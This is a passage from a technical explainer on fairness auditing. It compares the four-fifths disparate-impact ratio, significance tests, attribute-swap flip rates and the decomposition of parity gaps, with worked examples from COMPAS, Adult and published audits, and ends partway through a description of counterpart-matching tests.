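A group-blind model makes its decisions from x alone, so anyone who has x and the model could use those decisions to guess a person's sex. Feldman and colleagues use this to check a dataset for possible disparate impact. If every way of predicting sex from x has a balanced error rate above 1/2 − r₀/8, no group-blind model that approves a share r₀ of the women can have a ratio of 0.8 or less. For r₀ = 0.4 the limit is 0.45. An auditor could in principle clear a dataset this way before anyone trains a model on it, although a failure to predict sex might only mean that the auditor used a poor predictor. The method is also much less useful for selective decisions. If the bank approves only 2%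 of women, the limit is 0.4975, which is so close to the 0.5 of a coin toss that the auditor would need a great deal of data to show that every predictor's error rate is above it.

### Counting rejections instead of approvals

Suppose a bank approves 90% of men and 80% of women. The ratio is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths threshold. But the bank refuses 10% of men and 20% of women, so a woman is twice as likely as a man to be refused. Dividing the lower refusal rate by the higher gives 0.5, which would fail the same threshold. The parity gap is ten percentage points either way. Watkins and colleagues point out that swapping "yes" and "no" in Feldman's definition produces a different measure.

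Calculating the ratio from approval rates makes the test lenient when most people are approved and strict when few are. With a threshold of 0.8, the largest gap that passes is one-fifth of the privileged group's rate, which is 18 percentage points if that rate is 90% but only 0.4 points if it is 2%. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare a process that selects 2% of white and 1.5% of black applicants with one that selects 90% and 73%. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.81, so only the more selective process fails. Yet raising the black applicants' rate to the white applicants' rate would give them 5 more places per 1,000 black applicants in the selective process and 170 more in the other. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the selective process is the more serious threat to equal opportunity.

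One advantage of the ratio is that it determines the makeup of the group that gets in if equal numbers of black and white people apply. That group would be 43% black in the selective process and 45% black in the other. The ratio is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who cares about who ends up in a profession, though the gap is better for someone who cares about how many people lose an opportunity.

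### Small and large samples

The ratio measures how large a disparity is but not whether chance could easily have produced it. Suppose an employer hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. The ratio is 0.70, which fails. But if the employer had picked the 17 people at random, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would have occurred 52% of the time. Another employer hires 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.90, which passes, but random selection would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 100 billion attempts.

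A common way to check for statistical significance is to calculate

z = (r₁ − r₀) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)),

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the groups and r is the selection rate for everyone together. By the usual 5% convention, a difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The table applies this formula to several examples, using groups of 1,000 for Raghavan and Kim's percentages.

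| Privileged group selected | Unprivileged group selected | Ratio | Gap (points) | Four-fifths threshold | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 10 | Fails | 0.52 |
| 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 | 10 | Fails | 1.63 |
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 15 | Fails | 0.96 |
| 20 of 1,000 | 15 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Fails | 0.85 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 730 of 1,000 | 0.81 | 17 | Passes | 9.79 |
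| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 5 | Passes | 7.08 |

The two differences that pass the four-fifths threshold in these examples are almost certainly not due to chance, although every difference that fails it easily could be. In practice, the threshold and the significance test often agree, as they do for the COMPAS counts, where the ratio is 0.63 and z is about 18.

The first two rows come from Raghavan and Kim, who use them to compare a small firm with a larger one. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the threshold by disadvantaging men. They rightly call the larger firm's disparity clearly more meaningful, but even that disparity is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

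Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because almost any difference becomes significant in a large enough sample. With 100,000 people in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% give a z of about 4.5 and a ratio of 0.98. Raghavan and Kim report that courts consider both size and significance, but Tobia's *Disparate Statistics* describes a split among American appeals courts over whether small impacts matter.

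Small samples also affect fairness research. Lohia and colleagues test on 20% of each dataset, which for German Credit is only 200 people. They repeat the random split 25 times and show how much the results vary, which is much more informative than a single ratio.

### Moving the score threshold

An employer can also change the ratio without changing anyone's score. Suppose applicants take a test on which the privileged group averages 60 and the unprivileged group averages 55. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

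| Pass mark | Privileged group passing | Unprivileged group passing | Disparate-impact ratio | Lower rejection rate ÷ higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 70 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.27 | 0.98 |

The employer meets the four-fifths threshold with a pass mark of 50 and fails it with a pass mark of 60, although the ranking of applicants is the same. Raghavan and Kim warn that an employer could choose a pass mark that evens out the selection rates while the scores still strongly favour one group. If the employer then uses the scores to decide whom to interview first, the disadvantage returns at the interview stage, which the ratio for the test does not cover.

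The last column moves in the opposite direction because the disparity in rejections looks largest when rejections are rare. This probably explains why the racial disparity in COMPAS ratings looked larger when ProPublica counted only "high" scores as adverse, which made adverse ratings rarer.

### A screening rule with the name of a legal doctrine

Watkins and colleagues argue that computer scientists have confused three things called "disparate impact": a body of discrimination law, a finding by a court or regulator that someone has violated it, and a number. They trace the confusion to Feldman and colleagues' definition, under which a low ratio is disparate impact for any kind of decision, whereas under the Guidelines it is generally evidence of adverse impact for certain agencies that deal with employment. The definition also compares people with the majority group instead of the most successful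 one, which changes the ratio unless the majority is also the most successful group. In law, a disparity is only the start of a case, and the employer can then try to justify the practice.

Fairness toolkits spread the threshold further. Watkins and colleagues found that six of the seven they examined, all but Microsoft's Fairlearn, suggested 80%. The hiring-software company pymetrics described 0.80 in its Audit-AI toolkit as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas, an audit toolkit that shares its name with the flip-finding program, applied the range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures too, such as false positive rates.

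The toolkits had at least 600,000 downloads by February 2022, but the count doesn't show how many users misunderstood the law. Watkins and colleagues mention one data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn and borrowed 0.8 from AI Fairness 360. The confusion has also continued in research. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls the four-fifths rule the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States, whereas *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) treats it as a rule of thumb, citing Watkins and colleagues.

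The best defence of the ratio is that it was meant only to decide which cases deserve a closer look. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, the conference version of the same paper, trace the rule to Californian guidance from 1972. According to one account, the drafters wanted a statistical test but knew that the staff who would enforce the guidance could not run one. They chose 80% as a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. By 1978 the EEOC had up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to set priorities. In their questions and answers on the Guidelines, the agencies state that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition".

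The ratio has advantages for that purpose. An auditor needs only past decisions and each person's group to calculate it, so it can be used for decisions made by people as well as by software. Unlike a significance test, it also doesn't become stricter just because an employer is large.

But a screening device works only if somebody investigates the cases it flags. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) points out that employers have discarded even objective assessments that fail the threshold, to avoid a federal investigation. Some cases that deserve attention also pass the threshold, such as the selection rates of 90% and 73%. Anyone with a computer can now run a significance test, so the original reason for relying on the ratio alone no longer applies.

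Using 0.8 as a target is harder to defend. Developers can train a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping its ratio at 0.8 or above. Raghavan and Kim also describe firms that remove the features contributing to a disparity, rebuild the model, and repeat this until it passes. The final ratio is then weak evidence of fairness, because the developers chose the model for its ratio.

### Who was harmed, and why

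The ratio does not identify anyone whom a model has treated unfairly. Suppose a bank approves 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women. Approving five more women raises the ratio from 0.70 to 0.80, whether they are the most likely to repay, the least likely, or chosen at random. Lohia and colleagues therefore describe people as exchangeable, and their repair method uses this property.

A good ratio can also hide unfair treatment within a group. A bank that approves 50% of men and 50% of women has a ratio of 1, but it might approve 80% of women under 40 and 20% of an equal number of older women. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), in which Dwork and colleagues set out individual fairness, gives the example of firms that make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones, who would have the best chance of getting the job.

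The ratio also doesn't show what caused a disparity. The bank's 0.70 could arise because its model deducts points from women, because it relies on income and the women who applied earn less, or because the bank's advertising attracted fewer women with good credit. This is partly deliberate. The legal doctrine grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about job requirements that did not mention race. A test that detected only decisions based on race would have missed those requirements, whereas *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) calculates a ratio of 0.10 from the case's rates of 6% and 58%. But the bank still needs to know the cause to fix the problem, because deleting the sex column would stop the model from deducting points for sex but would do nothing about incomes or advertising.

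## How the two measures are linked, and four ways they disagree

An auditor who can query the bank's model can find out how much of a low ratio comes from the model's use of sex and how much from differences between the men and women who applied. To do this, the auditor splits the parity gap, here the men's approval rate minus the women's, into two parts. One part is the net flip rate, so the split also shows how the swap test and the ratio are related.

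### Splitting the parity gap

Let D be an applicant's actual group and X the rest of the record. The model receives d = 1 for privileged applicants and d = 0 for unprivileged ones, so the parity gap is

E[ŷ(X, 1) | D = 1] − E[ŷ(X, 0) | D = 0].

E[… | D = 1] means the average over the privileged group. Because a decision is always 0 or 1, its average is the share of people who get a 1. The two averages differ both in the people they cover and in the value of d. To separate these differences, the auditor calculates a third average, E[ŷ(X, 1) | D = 0], which is the share of unprivileged people the model would approve if it received d = 1 for all of them. Adding and subtracting this average leaves the total unchanged:

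parity gap = E[ŷ(X, 1) − ŷ(X, 0) | D = 0] + (E[ŷ(X, 1) | D = 1] − E[ŷ(X, 1) | D = 0]).

The term before the plus sign compares the same people under two values of d. Someone who would gain from the swap contributes 1, someone who would lose contributes −1, and everyone else contributes 0. The average is the net flip rate, which is the direct part of the gap. The term in brackets is the composition part. It compares people from the two groups under the same value of d, so it can only come from differences in the groups' other features.

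Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans. The bank approves men with strong or medium credit records, but only women with strong ones.

| | Strong record | Medium record | Weak record | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 300 | 200 | 800 |
| Women | 300 | 200 | 500 | 300 |

The parity gap is 50 percentage points and the ratio is 0.375. If the model scored every woman's application as a man's, the bank would approve 500 women, or 50%. The direct part of the gap is 50% − 30% = 20 points, and the composition part is 80% − 50% = 30 points. Approving women on the same terms as men would raise the ratio to 0.625, which is still below the four-fifths threshold.

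The equation holds exactly for any model and any set of applicants. To get the ratio from it, let r₁ be the privileged group's selection rate, N the net flip rate and C the composition part. The unprivileged group's rate is r₁ − N − C, so

disparate-impact ratio = 1 − (N + C)/r₁.

The swap test provides information about N only, while the ratio depends on N, C and r₁.

### Starting from the other group

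The auditor could instead ask how many men the bank would approve if it treated them as women. The split is then

parity gap = E[ŷ(X, 1) − ŷ(X, 0) | D = 1] + (E[ŷ(X, 0) | D = 1] − E[ŷ(X, 0) | D = 0]).

In the example, if the bank treated men as it treats women, it would approve 500 of the 1,000 men instead of 800. The direct part is now 30 points and the composition part is 20. The direct part is larger because sex only matters for people with medium records, and more men than women have medium records. An auditor investigating harm to women has a good reason to report the direct part as 20 points instead, since that figure counts the women who lost loans. The figure of 30 counts the men who got loans they would have been refused as women.

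Social scientists have faced this choice for decades. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes how the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa split differences between two groups' rates, such as death rates, in 1955. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published similar methods for wages in 1973 without knowing of her work. Kitagawa's two-part formula averages the two versions, which would give 25 points for each part of the bank's gap. Her three-part formula reports the overlap separately, which would give 20 points for the direct part, 20 for composition and 10 for the interaction between them.

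The auditor of a model can submit the altered record and see the decision, so the direct part contains only the model's use of d. An economist studying wages can't observe what an employer would have paid the same woman as a man, and so has to estimate it from the pay of men with similar records. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) describes the economists' counterpart of the direct part as a residual, which is whatever the recorded differences between the groups cannot explain. That residual may include the effect of skills that nobody recorded.

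The choice of starting group can even reverse the sign of the direct part. Suppose the decision tree that approves men for high incomes and women for large savings is applied to 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Among the men, 600 have only a high income and 200 have only large savings. Among the women, 200 have only a high income and 600 have only large savings. The bank approves 600 people from each group, so the ratio is 1. If it treated the women as men, it would approve only 200 of them, which gives a direct part of −40 points. If it treated the men as women, it would approve only 200 men, which gives +40. An auditor who reported only one of these figures could conclude that the model's use of sex strongly favours women or strongly favours men, depending on the starting group.

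This also happens with real data. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) divided the gap between men's and women's death rates in intensive care into parts, using 139 subsets of a hospital dataset. With linear regression, changing the reference group reversed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets. With TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on tables of data, it did so in 76. Most of these reversals could be noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level. But Quintero and colleagues prove that reversals can occur even with unlimited data, and they recommend always reporting both versions. They are wary of averaging the two, which would give a direct part of exactly zero for the income-and-savings bank.

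An auditor who has run the swap test on both groups needs no extra work to follow this advice, because the test produces all four averages. The advice matters most for models whose decisions flip in both directions. In a plain logistic model, all flips go in the same direction, so the direct part can change size but not sign.

### Causal versions of the split

The composition part doesn't show why the groups' features differ. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, divide the parity gap into three effects. The direct effect is the change in the prediction when the protected attribute changes and everything else stays the same. The indirect effect runs through features that the attribute may influence. For example, race may affect a person's criminal record through biased policing. The spurious effect comes from features, such as age, that are associated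 with the attribute but not caused by it.

If the auditor can set every input to the model, the direct effect for the starting group equals the net flip rate in that group. The indirect and spurious effects make up the composition part. Separating them requires assumptions about what causes what, including that no hidden factor influences both a person's group and the decision. Computing the net flip rate doesn't require these assumptions. The auditor must still choose a starting group, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the three-part formula for either starting group.

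Plečko and Bareinboim applied their formula to COMPAS, starting from white defendants. They estimated that a change of race alone would raise the chance of an adverse prediction by 6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 3. The indirect effect added 7.7 points and the spurious effect 3.8, so the direct effect made up roughly a third of the total gap of about 17.5 points. But they estimated these effects from recorded predictions, without rerunning Northpointe's software with a different race on file. If the software used relevant information missing from ProPublica's data, the influence of that information could appear in the direct effect. The 6-point estimate is therefore much weaker evidence that race changed individual decisions than a flip rate of 6% would be.

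The same caution applies to *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026), which attributes about 16 points of a 19-point income gap between men and women in the Adult data to a direct effect of sex. The gap is in people's actual incomes, and nobody can observe what a person would have earned if only their sex had been different. A model trained on the same data could have any net flip rate, including zero.

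*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), an earlier work on the same approach, shows that the same parity gap can have different causes. It compares two accounts of a university's admissions, inspired by a well-known study of Berkeley. In the first, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, while the rest apply to arts departments, which admit 10%. The university ignores gender but admits 59% of men and 45% of women because more men apply to science. In the second, the university admits 24% of men and 10% of women, whichever department they apply to. The parity gap is 14 points in both accounts, but the direct part is 0 in the first and 14 in the second.

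The ratios in this example, 0.76 and 0.42, differ only because the second account has lower admission rates. A university that ignored departments and admitted 59% of men and 45% of women because of their gender would also have a ratio of 0.76.

### Four ways to disagree

The table shows four kinds of disagreement, with 1,000 applicants in each group. The direct and composition parts are in percentage points, and the direct part uses the unprivileged group.

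| Case | Privileged approved | Unprivileged approved | Ratio | Unprivileged people who flip | Direct part | Composition part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite rules | 500 | 500 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Different credit histories | 600 | 300 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Parts that cancel | 500 | 500 | 1.00 | 100 | 10 | −10 |
| Rare approvals | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 15 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Common approvals | 800 | 700 | 0.875 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

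**Opposite rules.** The model approves privileged applicants with long credit histories and unprivileged applicants with short ones. Half of each group has a long history, so the model approves 500 people from each. Swapping any applicant's group would reverse the decision, so the flip rate is 100%. The ratio is still 1, because 500 unprivileged people would gain approval from the swap and 500 would lose it.

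Such a model is unlikely, but Galhotra and colleagues describe a similar, more plausible case. A lender gives loans to the 30% of one racial group with the most savings and to a random 30% of another. The approval rates are equal, but savings help applicants in only one group.

The flip rate can rise without a consistent change in group disparity. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compares language models' decisions with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the flip rate in all nine settings, but group disparity rose in four, fell in four and stayed about the same in one. For the model QwQ, disparity fell by 0.018 on Adult and rose by 0.035 on COMPAS. An auditor who looked only at group disparity on Adult would have concluded that reasoning made QwQ fairer, even though more of its decisions depended on the protected attribute.

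**Different credit histories.** The model approves everyone with a long credit history and nobody else. The privileged group has 600 such people and the unprivileged group has 300. Nobody's decision flips when their group is changed, but the disparate-impact ratio is 0.5. The composition part accounts for the whole gap, as it must for any group-blind model.

Galhotra and colleagues give a real example of this kind. In 2016, Amazon used software to decide which parts of American cities would get free same-day delivery. The software excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood qualified. A swap test on race would have detected no discrimination, because the software did not explicitly consider race.

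**Parts that cancel.** Here the unprivileged group has stronger applicants, 600 of whom have long credit histories, compared with 500 in the privileged group. The model approves all 500 privileged applicants with long histories but refuses 100 of the 600 unprivileged ones because of their group. Both groups get 500 approvals. The direct part (+10 points) and the composition part (−10 points) cancel, so the ratio is 1 even though the model discriminated against 100 people.

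This can happen whenever an unprivileged group is better qualified on average, for instance because weaker candidates expect rejection and don't apply. Removing discrimination can then move the ratio away from 1. If the bank approved the 100 people it had wrongly refused, the ratio would rise to 1.2, which still passes the two-sided test. But a bank aiming for a ratio of exactly 1 would have a reason to keep discriminating.

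**Rare and common approvals.** In the last two rows, the groups have identical credit histories, so the composition part is zero and the whole difference in approvals comes from the model's use of d. The ratio fails in the row with rare approvals, where 15 people lose an approval, but passes in the row with common approvals, where 100 do.

With C = 0, the ratio is 1 − N/r₁, so the limit of one-fifth of the privileged group's selection rate applies to the net flip rate. The ratio fails exactly when

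N > r₁/5.

At a selection rate of 5% the limit is 1 percentage point, and at 80% it is 16 points. Without a composition part, a model with a net flip rate above 20% always fails, since r₁ can't exceed 100%. If the model favours the unprivileged group instead, the ratio rises above 1.25 when the net flip rate falls below −r₁/4.

With a composition part, the ratio fails when N + C is more than r₁/5, so better qualifications in the unprivileged group leave room for more discrimination. Suppose again that 500 privileged and 600 unprivileged people are qualified because they have long credit histories. The bank could refuse 200 of those 600, or one in three, because of their group and still pass, since approving the other 400 gives a ratio of 0.8.

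### Themis's twenty systems

Galhotra and colleagues used Themis to test 20 versions of eight decision systems, trained on Adult or German Credit. Twelve of the versions came from methods designed to avoid discrimination by race or sex. Themis estimated each version's flip rate and its group score, which is the highest group's selection rate minus the lowest group's. The table shows some of the results for Adult.

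| System | Designed to avoid bias by | Tested for bias by | Group score | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified decision tree | Sex | Sex | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Modified decision tree | Sex | Race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
| Modified naive Bayes | Race | Sex | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Modified logistic regression | Race | Sex | 8.90% | 7.20% |
| Standard logistic regression | Neither | Race | 0.02% | 2.80% |

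The decision tree in the top row is a real example of flips that cancel. If the records for men and women have the same mix of other features, the group score is the difference between the shares of records that flip in each direction, and the flip rate is their sum. About 5.9% of records must then flip one way and 5.4% the other. The method's designers changed how the tree chooses its splits so that its predictions would depend less on sex. The tree equalised the selection rates only by favouring men in some parts and women in others. Its decisions also depended heavily on race, which it was not designed to protect.

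For most of the other systems, the two scores are close because they are mathematically linked. Galhotra and colleagues prove that over all possible inputs, the group score cannot exceed the flip rate. The full set of possible inputs contains every combination of the other features once for each value of d, so the two groups are identical except for d, and the composition part is zero. The parity gap is then the average of ŷ(x, 1) − ŷ(x, 0), which counts flips with a sign. The flip rate counts the same flips without a sign, so it is at least as large. The two are equal if all flips go the same way.

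In seven comparisons, including two in the table, the group score breaks this rule by exceeding the flip rate. The excess is at most 1.7 percentage points and is probably sampling error, because Themis estimates the scores from random records. Sampling error may also explain the difference between the standard logistic regression's two scores. If that model had no product terms, it could not flip people both ways, so its two scores would have to be equal. An error of a few points would not explain the decision tree's 11.27%, though.

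The theorem does not apply to a bank's real applicants, because real groups rarely have the same features. A low flip rate on random records guarantees a small parity gap only on random records, not among the people who apply. One of the four cases in the table has a parity gap of 30 points even though its flip rate is zero.

### Checking the equation on an audit of COMPAS data

Jay Barach's *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (August 2026) reports a ratio and a count of flips for the same model, so its results can test the equation. Barach trained a logistic regression on ProPublica's COMPAS file, with race as an input, and tested it on 1,584 defendants. The audit runs the model on each record twice, once unchanged and once with the protected features changed to a privileged baseline. Barach calls a decision "harmed" if it is unfavourable for the original record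 and favourable after the change.

The model's disparate-impact ratio was 0.645 and its parity gap was 27.2 percentage points. Together, these two numbers determine the selection rates. If r₁ is the selection rate for white defendants, then r₁ − 0.645r₁ = 0.272, so r₁ = 0.77 and the rate for black defendants is 0.49.

Barach found harm in 2.65% of all decisions, affecting about 42 people. They must all be black, because the audit does not change white defendants' records. Black defendants made up 60% of the data, so these 42 people are about 4.4% of that group. Approving them would raise the group's approval rate from 0.494 to 0.538 and the ratio to 0.538/0.766 = 0.70. When Barach corrected the flagged decisions, the ratio rose to 0.703, as the equation predicts.

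The net flip rate of 4.4 points accounts for about a sixth of the 27.2-point gap. The remaining 22.8 points are the composition part, which comes from differences in features such as age and previous offences. An auditor who saw only the ratio might expect removing race from the decisions to fix most of the problem, and one who saw only that 97% of decisions stayed the same when race was swapped might think there was hardly a problem.

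### Are they two views of the same quantity?

Barach does not draw this conclusion. Barach argues that the average change in score under the swap adds up to the group disparity, so the change in one person's score and the group measure are "two views of the same quantity". Barach calculates each group's average shift, in points on a 100-point scale, and compares the difference between these averages with the parity gap.

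| Dataset and attribute | Average shift, privileged | Average shift, unprivileged | Difference | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | +7.49 | −7.95 | 15.44 | 17.0 |
| Adult, race | +3.55 | −4.32 | 7.87 | 8.7 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.00 | −1.21 | 1.21 | 27.2 |

The two numbers are close for Adult but differ by a factor of more than 20 for COMPAS. COMPAS has the largest parity gap in the table and the smallest shift, so the two measures also rank the three datasets differently. Only the direction matches for all three.

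There are two reasons for the mismatch. One is that Barach's formula for the difference in shifts adds up only the protected features. For a linear score, the full gap between the groups' average scores is

Σ w_j(difference in protected feature j) + Σ w_i(difference in other feature i),

and the shifts measure only the sum on the left. The sum on the right is the composition part for scores, which can be far larger. Barach acknowledges its effect elsewhere in the paper, where correlated "merit" features explain why the corrected ratios stay below 0.8. That explanation is right, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the shift and the parity gap are the same quantity.

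The other reason is that a small gap in scores can produce a large gap in decisions. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give an extreme example. An employer has hired 51% of men and 49% of women, and it trains a model whose only input is an applicant's sex. The model gives every man a score of 0.51 and every woman 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, the employer hires every man and no women, so a 2-point gap in scores becomes a 100-point gap in decisions.

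Thresholds may have increased the gap in Barach's COMPAS model too. In the data, 61% of white defendants and 48% of black defendants did not reoffend within two years, a gap of 13 points, but the gap in the model's decisions is twice that. The threshold also explains how an average shift of only 1.21 points could change the decision for 4.4% of black defendants, since many of them must have had scores just below it.

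### The Adult results

The Adult results are harder to interpret. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the ratio for sex from 0.078 to 0.449 and the ratio for race from 0.386 to 0.582. Other numbers in the paper contradict the conclusion these increases seem to strongly support, that most of the disparity came from the model's direct use of sex and race.

Barach changed sex, race and whether the applicant was over 40 all at once. The audit flagged 8.0% of all decisions, but only 0.90% of all decisions harmed the applicant. The other flagged decisions, 7.1% of the total, must have been favourable as recorded and unfavourable after the change. Since the model gave only 12.8% of people the favourable outcome, the "correction" withdrew more than half of all approvals.

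The starting ratio of 0.078 and the parity gap of 17.0 points imply that the model approved about 18.4% of men and 1.4% of women. Even if every harmed person were a woman, approving them all would raise the women's rate only to about 4.2% and the ratio to 0.23. The rest of the improvement to 0.449 must have come from withdrawing men's approvals. The final ratio and the number of approvals left after the correction imply that the men's rate fell to about 8%, while the women's rate rose to less than 4%.

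Changing men's protected attributes to the baseline values lowered their scores by 7.49 points on average (a shift of +7.49), which suggests that something was also wrong with the baseline. Barach intended it to represent a member of the advantaged group, so that people already in that group would keep the same score. In a logistic regression, moving people to the better-scoring value of every protected attribute can only raise their scores or leave them unchanged.

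Age may be the cause. Barach coded people over 40 as disadvantaged because American law protects them from age discrimination, but older people tend to earn more. If the model gave older people higher scores, recording them as younger would have lowered their scores. Alternatively, the audit may have used average values by mistake. Barach rescaled each feature to a mean of zero, so setting a feature to zero would give everyone the average value instead of the privileged one. Either error would also make the close match between shifts and parity gaps on Adult less meaningful. To find the direct part for sex, Barach would have had to change sex alone and report the results for women.

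The audit is mainly meant to find the affected individuals, and Barach reports that it does this well. Ranking Adult decisions by the size of the shift separated flips from other decisions with an AUC of 0.963. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flip ranks above a randomly chosen non-flip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking by group membership scored 0.672, and ranking by closeness to the threshold scored 0.883. A ratio Barach used in an earlier version, the protected features' share of everything that influenced the score, had an AUC of only 0.265. It gave high ranks to people whose scores were so low that no swap could have changed the decision.

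One rejected applicant had a score of 28.1 as recorded and 66.3 after the change. Someone in that position can use this result to challenge the rejection, but a ratio of 0.078 would not support a challenge by itself. The accompanying explanation is less reliable. It assigns 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, which accounts for only 21.5 points of the 38.1-point change, because Barach itemises the effects with a linear approximation of the model.

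The ranking results are also less useful than they seem, because the two queries for each applicant already reveal whether the decision changes and in which direction. A list of every harmed applicant, made from those queries, would contain 0.90% of the decisions. Barach reports that a reviewer using the ranking could find half of the harmed applicants by checking the top 1% of decisions, but would have to check 34% to find four-fifths of them.

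## What changing only the protected attribute leaves out

Barach's COMPAS audit changed each black defendant's race but not their previous offences. Most of the gap between the groups came from features like previous offences, so the audit could not explain it. Critics of the swap test consider this a basic flaw, because the test holds fixed the many features that correlate with a protected attribute. For example, women tend to have longer hair than men and often work in different occupations, and black and white people in a segregated city live in different neighbourhoods.

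The altered record may therefore not describe a realistic person. Changing only the sex in a married woman's record from the Adult data, for example, produces a man listed as a wife. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) object to Themis and similar tools for this reason in *FlipTest*. A model learns from real people's records, so its response to an unrealistic one may be a poor guide to how it would treat a real man in a similar position. How much this matters depends on the model. In a plain logistic regression, the swap changes the weighted sum by the same amount, α, whatever the rest of the record contains. A neural network can respond erratically to a combination of attributes that was absent from its training data, so a flip on such a record is weaker evidence.

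The swap test also misses discrimination through proxies, as with Amazon's delivery areas. If an employer's model doesn't use sex but rejects a woman for her long hair, it will reject her again after the swap, because her hair is still long.

This part of the objection holds only if the model has no good reason to use the feature. Hair length is irrelevant to most jobs, but work experience usually isn't, even if men have more of it on average. Two alternatives to the swap test let other features change along with the attribute, but someone still has to decide which features should change.

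### Changing what the attribute causes

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed changing the protected attribute together with everything it causes. This requires a causal model, which is a set of equations that show how each feature depends on other features and on background factors, U, that nobody observes. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record (x, d), every possible output y and every other value d′ of the attribute,

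P(ŷ_{D←d}(U) = y | X = x, D = d) = P(ŷ_{D←d′}(U) = y | X = x, D = d).

Here ŷ_{D←d′}(U) is the output the person would have received if their attribute had been d′ and the features that depend on it had changed accordingly. To calculate it, the auditor uses the person's record to infer their background factors, sets the attribute to d′, and recalculates the other features and the model's output.

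Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race like red cars more than other people, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. To put numbers on this, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, which is also their true accident risk, and x be their taste for red cars. Suppose x = U + 2 for members of that race and x = U for everyone else. A member of that race with x = 5 has U = 3, and would have had x = 3 as a member of another race.

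| How the insurer predicts risk | Prediction for the actual record | After changing race only | After changing race and its effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses x and ignores race | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Uses x, but subtracts 2 for members of that race | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The insurer that ignores race passes the swap test, but it overcharges this driver and is not counterfactually fair. The insurer that corrects for race predicts everyone's risk accurately and is counterfactually fair, but it fails the swap test. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model of this kind, an ordinary regression on both race and car colour produces the corrected prediction, so deleting race from the data would introduce unfairness.

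They also prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only information that the attribute does not affect. In the insurance example, this means using U. In lending, if sex affects income, it could mean ignoring income or replacing it with an estimate of the background factors behind it. Many banks would consider that too strict. Kusner and colleagues allow for narrower versions that accept some effects of the attribute, but somebody then has to decide which effects to accept.

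The harder problem is getting the causal model right. In the insurance example, data could show that the taste for red cars is 2 points higher on average among members of one race, but not that every individual's taste would change by exactly 2, because nobody can observe the same driver as a member of both races. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original proposal, acknowledges this limitation and quotes the proposal's warning that equations of this kind are in general "unfalsifiable even if interventional data for all variables is available".

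Silva also discusses a practical objection. Suppose a business owner is more likely to default because local customers are prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. A counterfactually fair prediction takes into account how the business would have done without that prejudice, but the owner still has to repay the loan in a prejudiced community. Silva answers that governments, charities or banks could share the cost of failure, for instance through public funds or tax incentives. This is a reasonable policy, but the need for it shows that a counterfactually fair score is not simply a forecast of who will repay.

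### Pairing each person with a counterpart

Black and colleagues avoid the need for a causal model by comparing each person with a similar member of the other group. To compare women with men, an auditor can follow these steps:

1. Take equal numbers of women and men.
2. Measure the distance between every woman and every man. Black and colleagues add up the differences between their features and square the total.
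3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport mapping, because the same method finds the cheapest way to move goods from one set of places to another.
4. Run the model on both members of each pair, and record a flip if the decisions differ.

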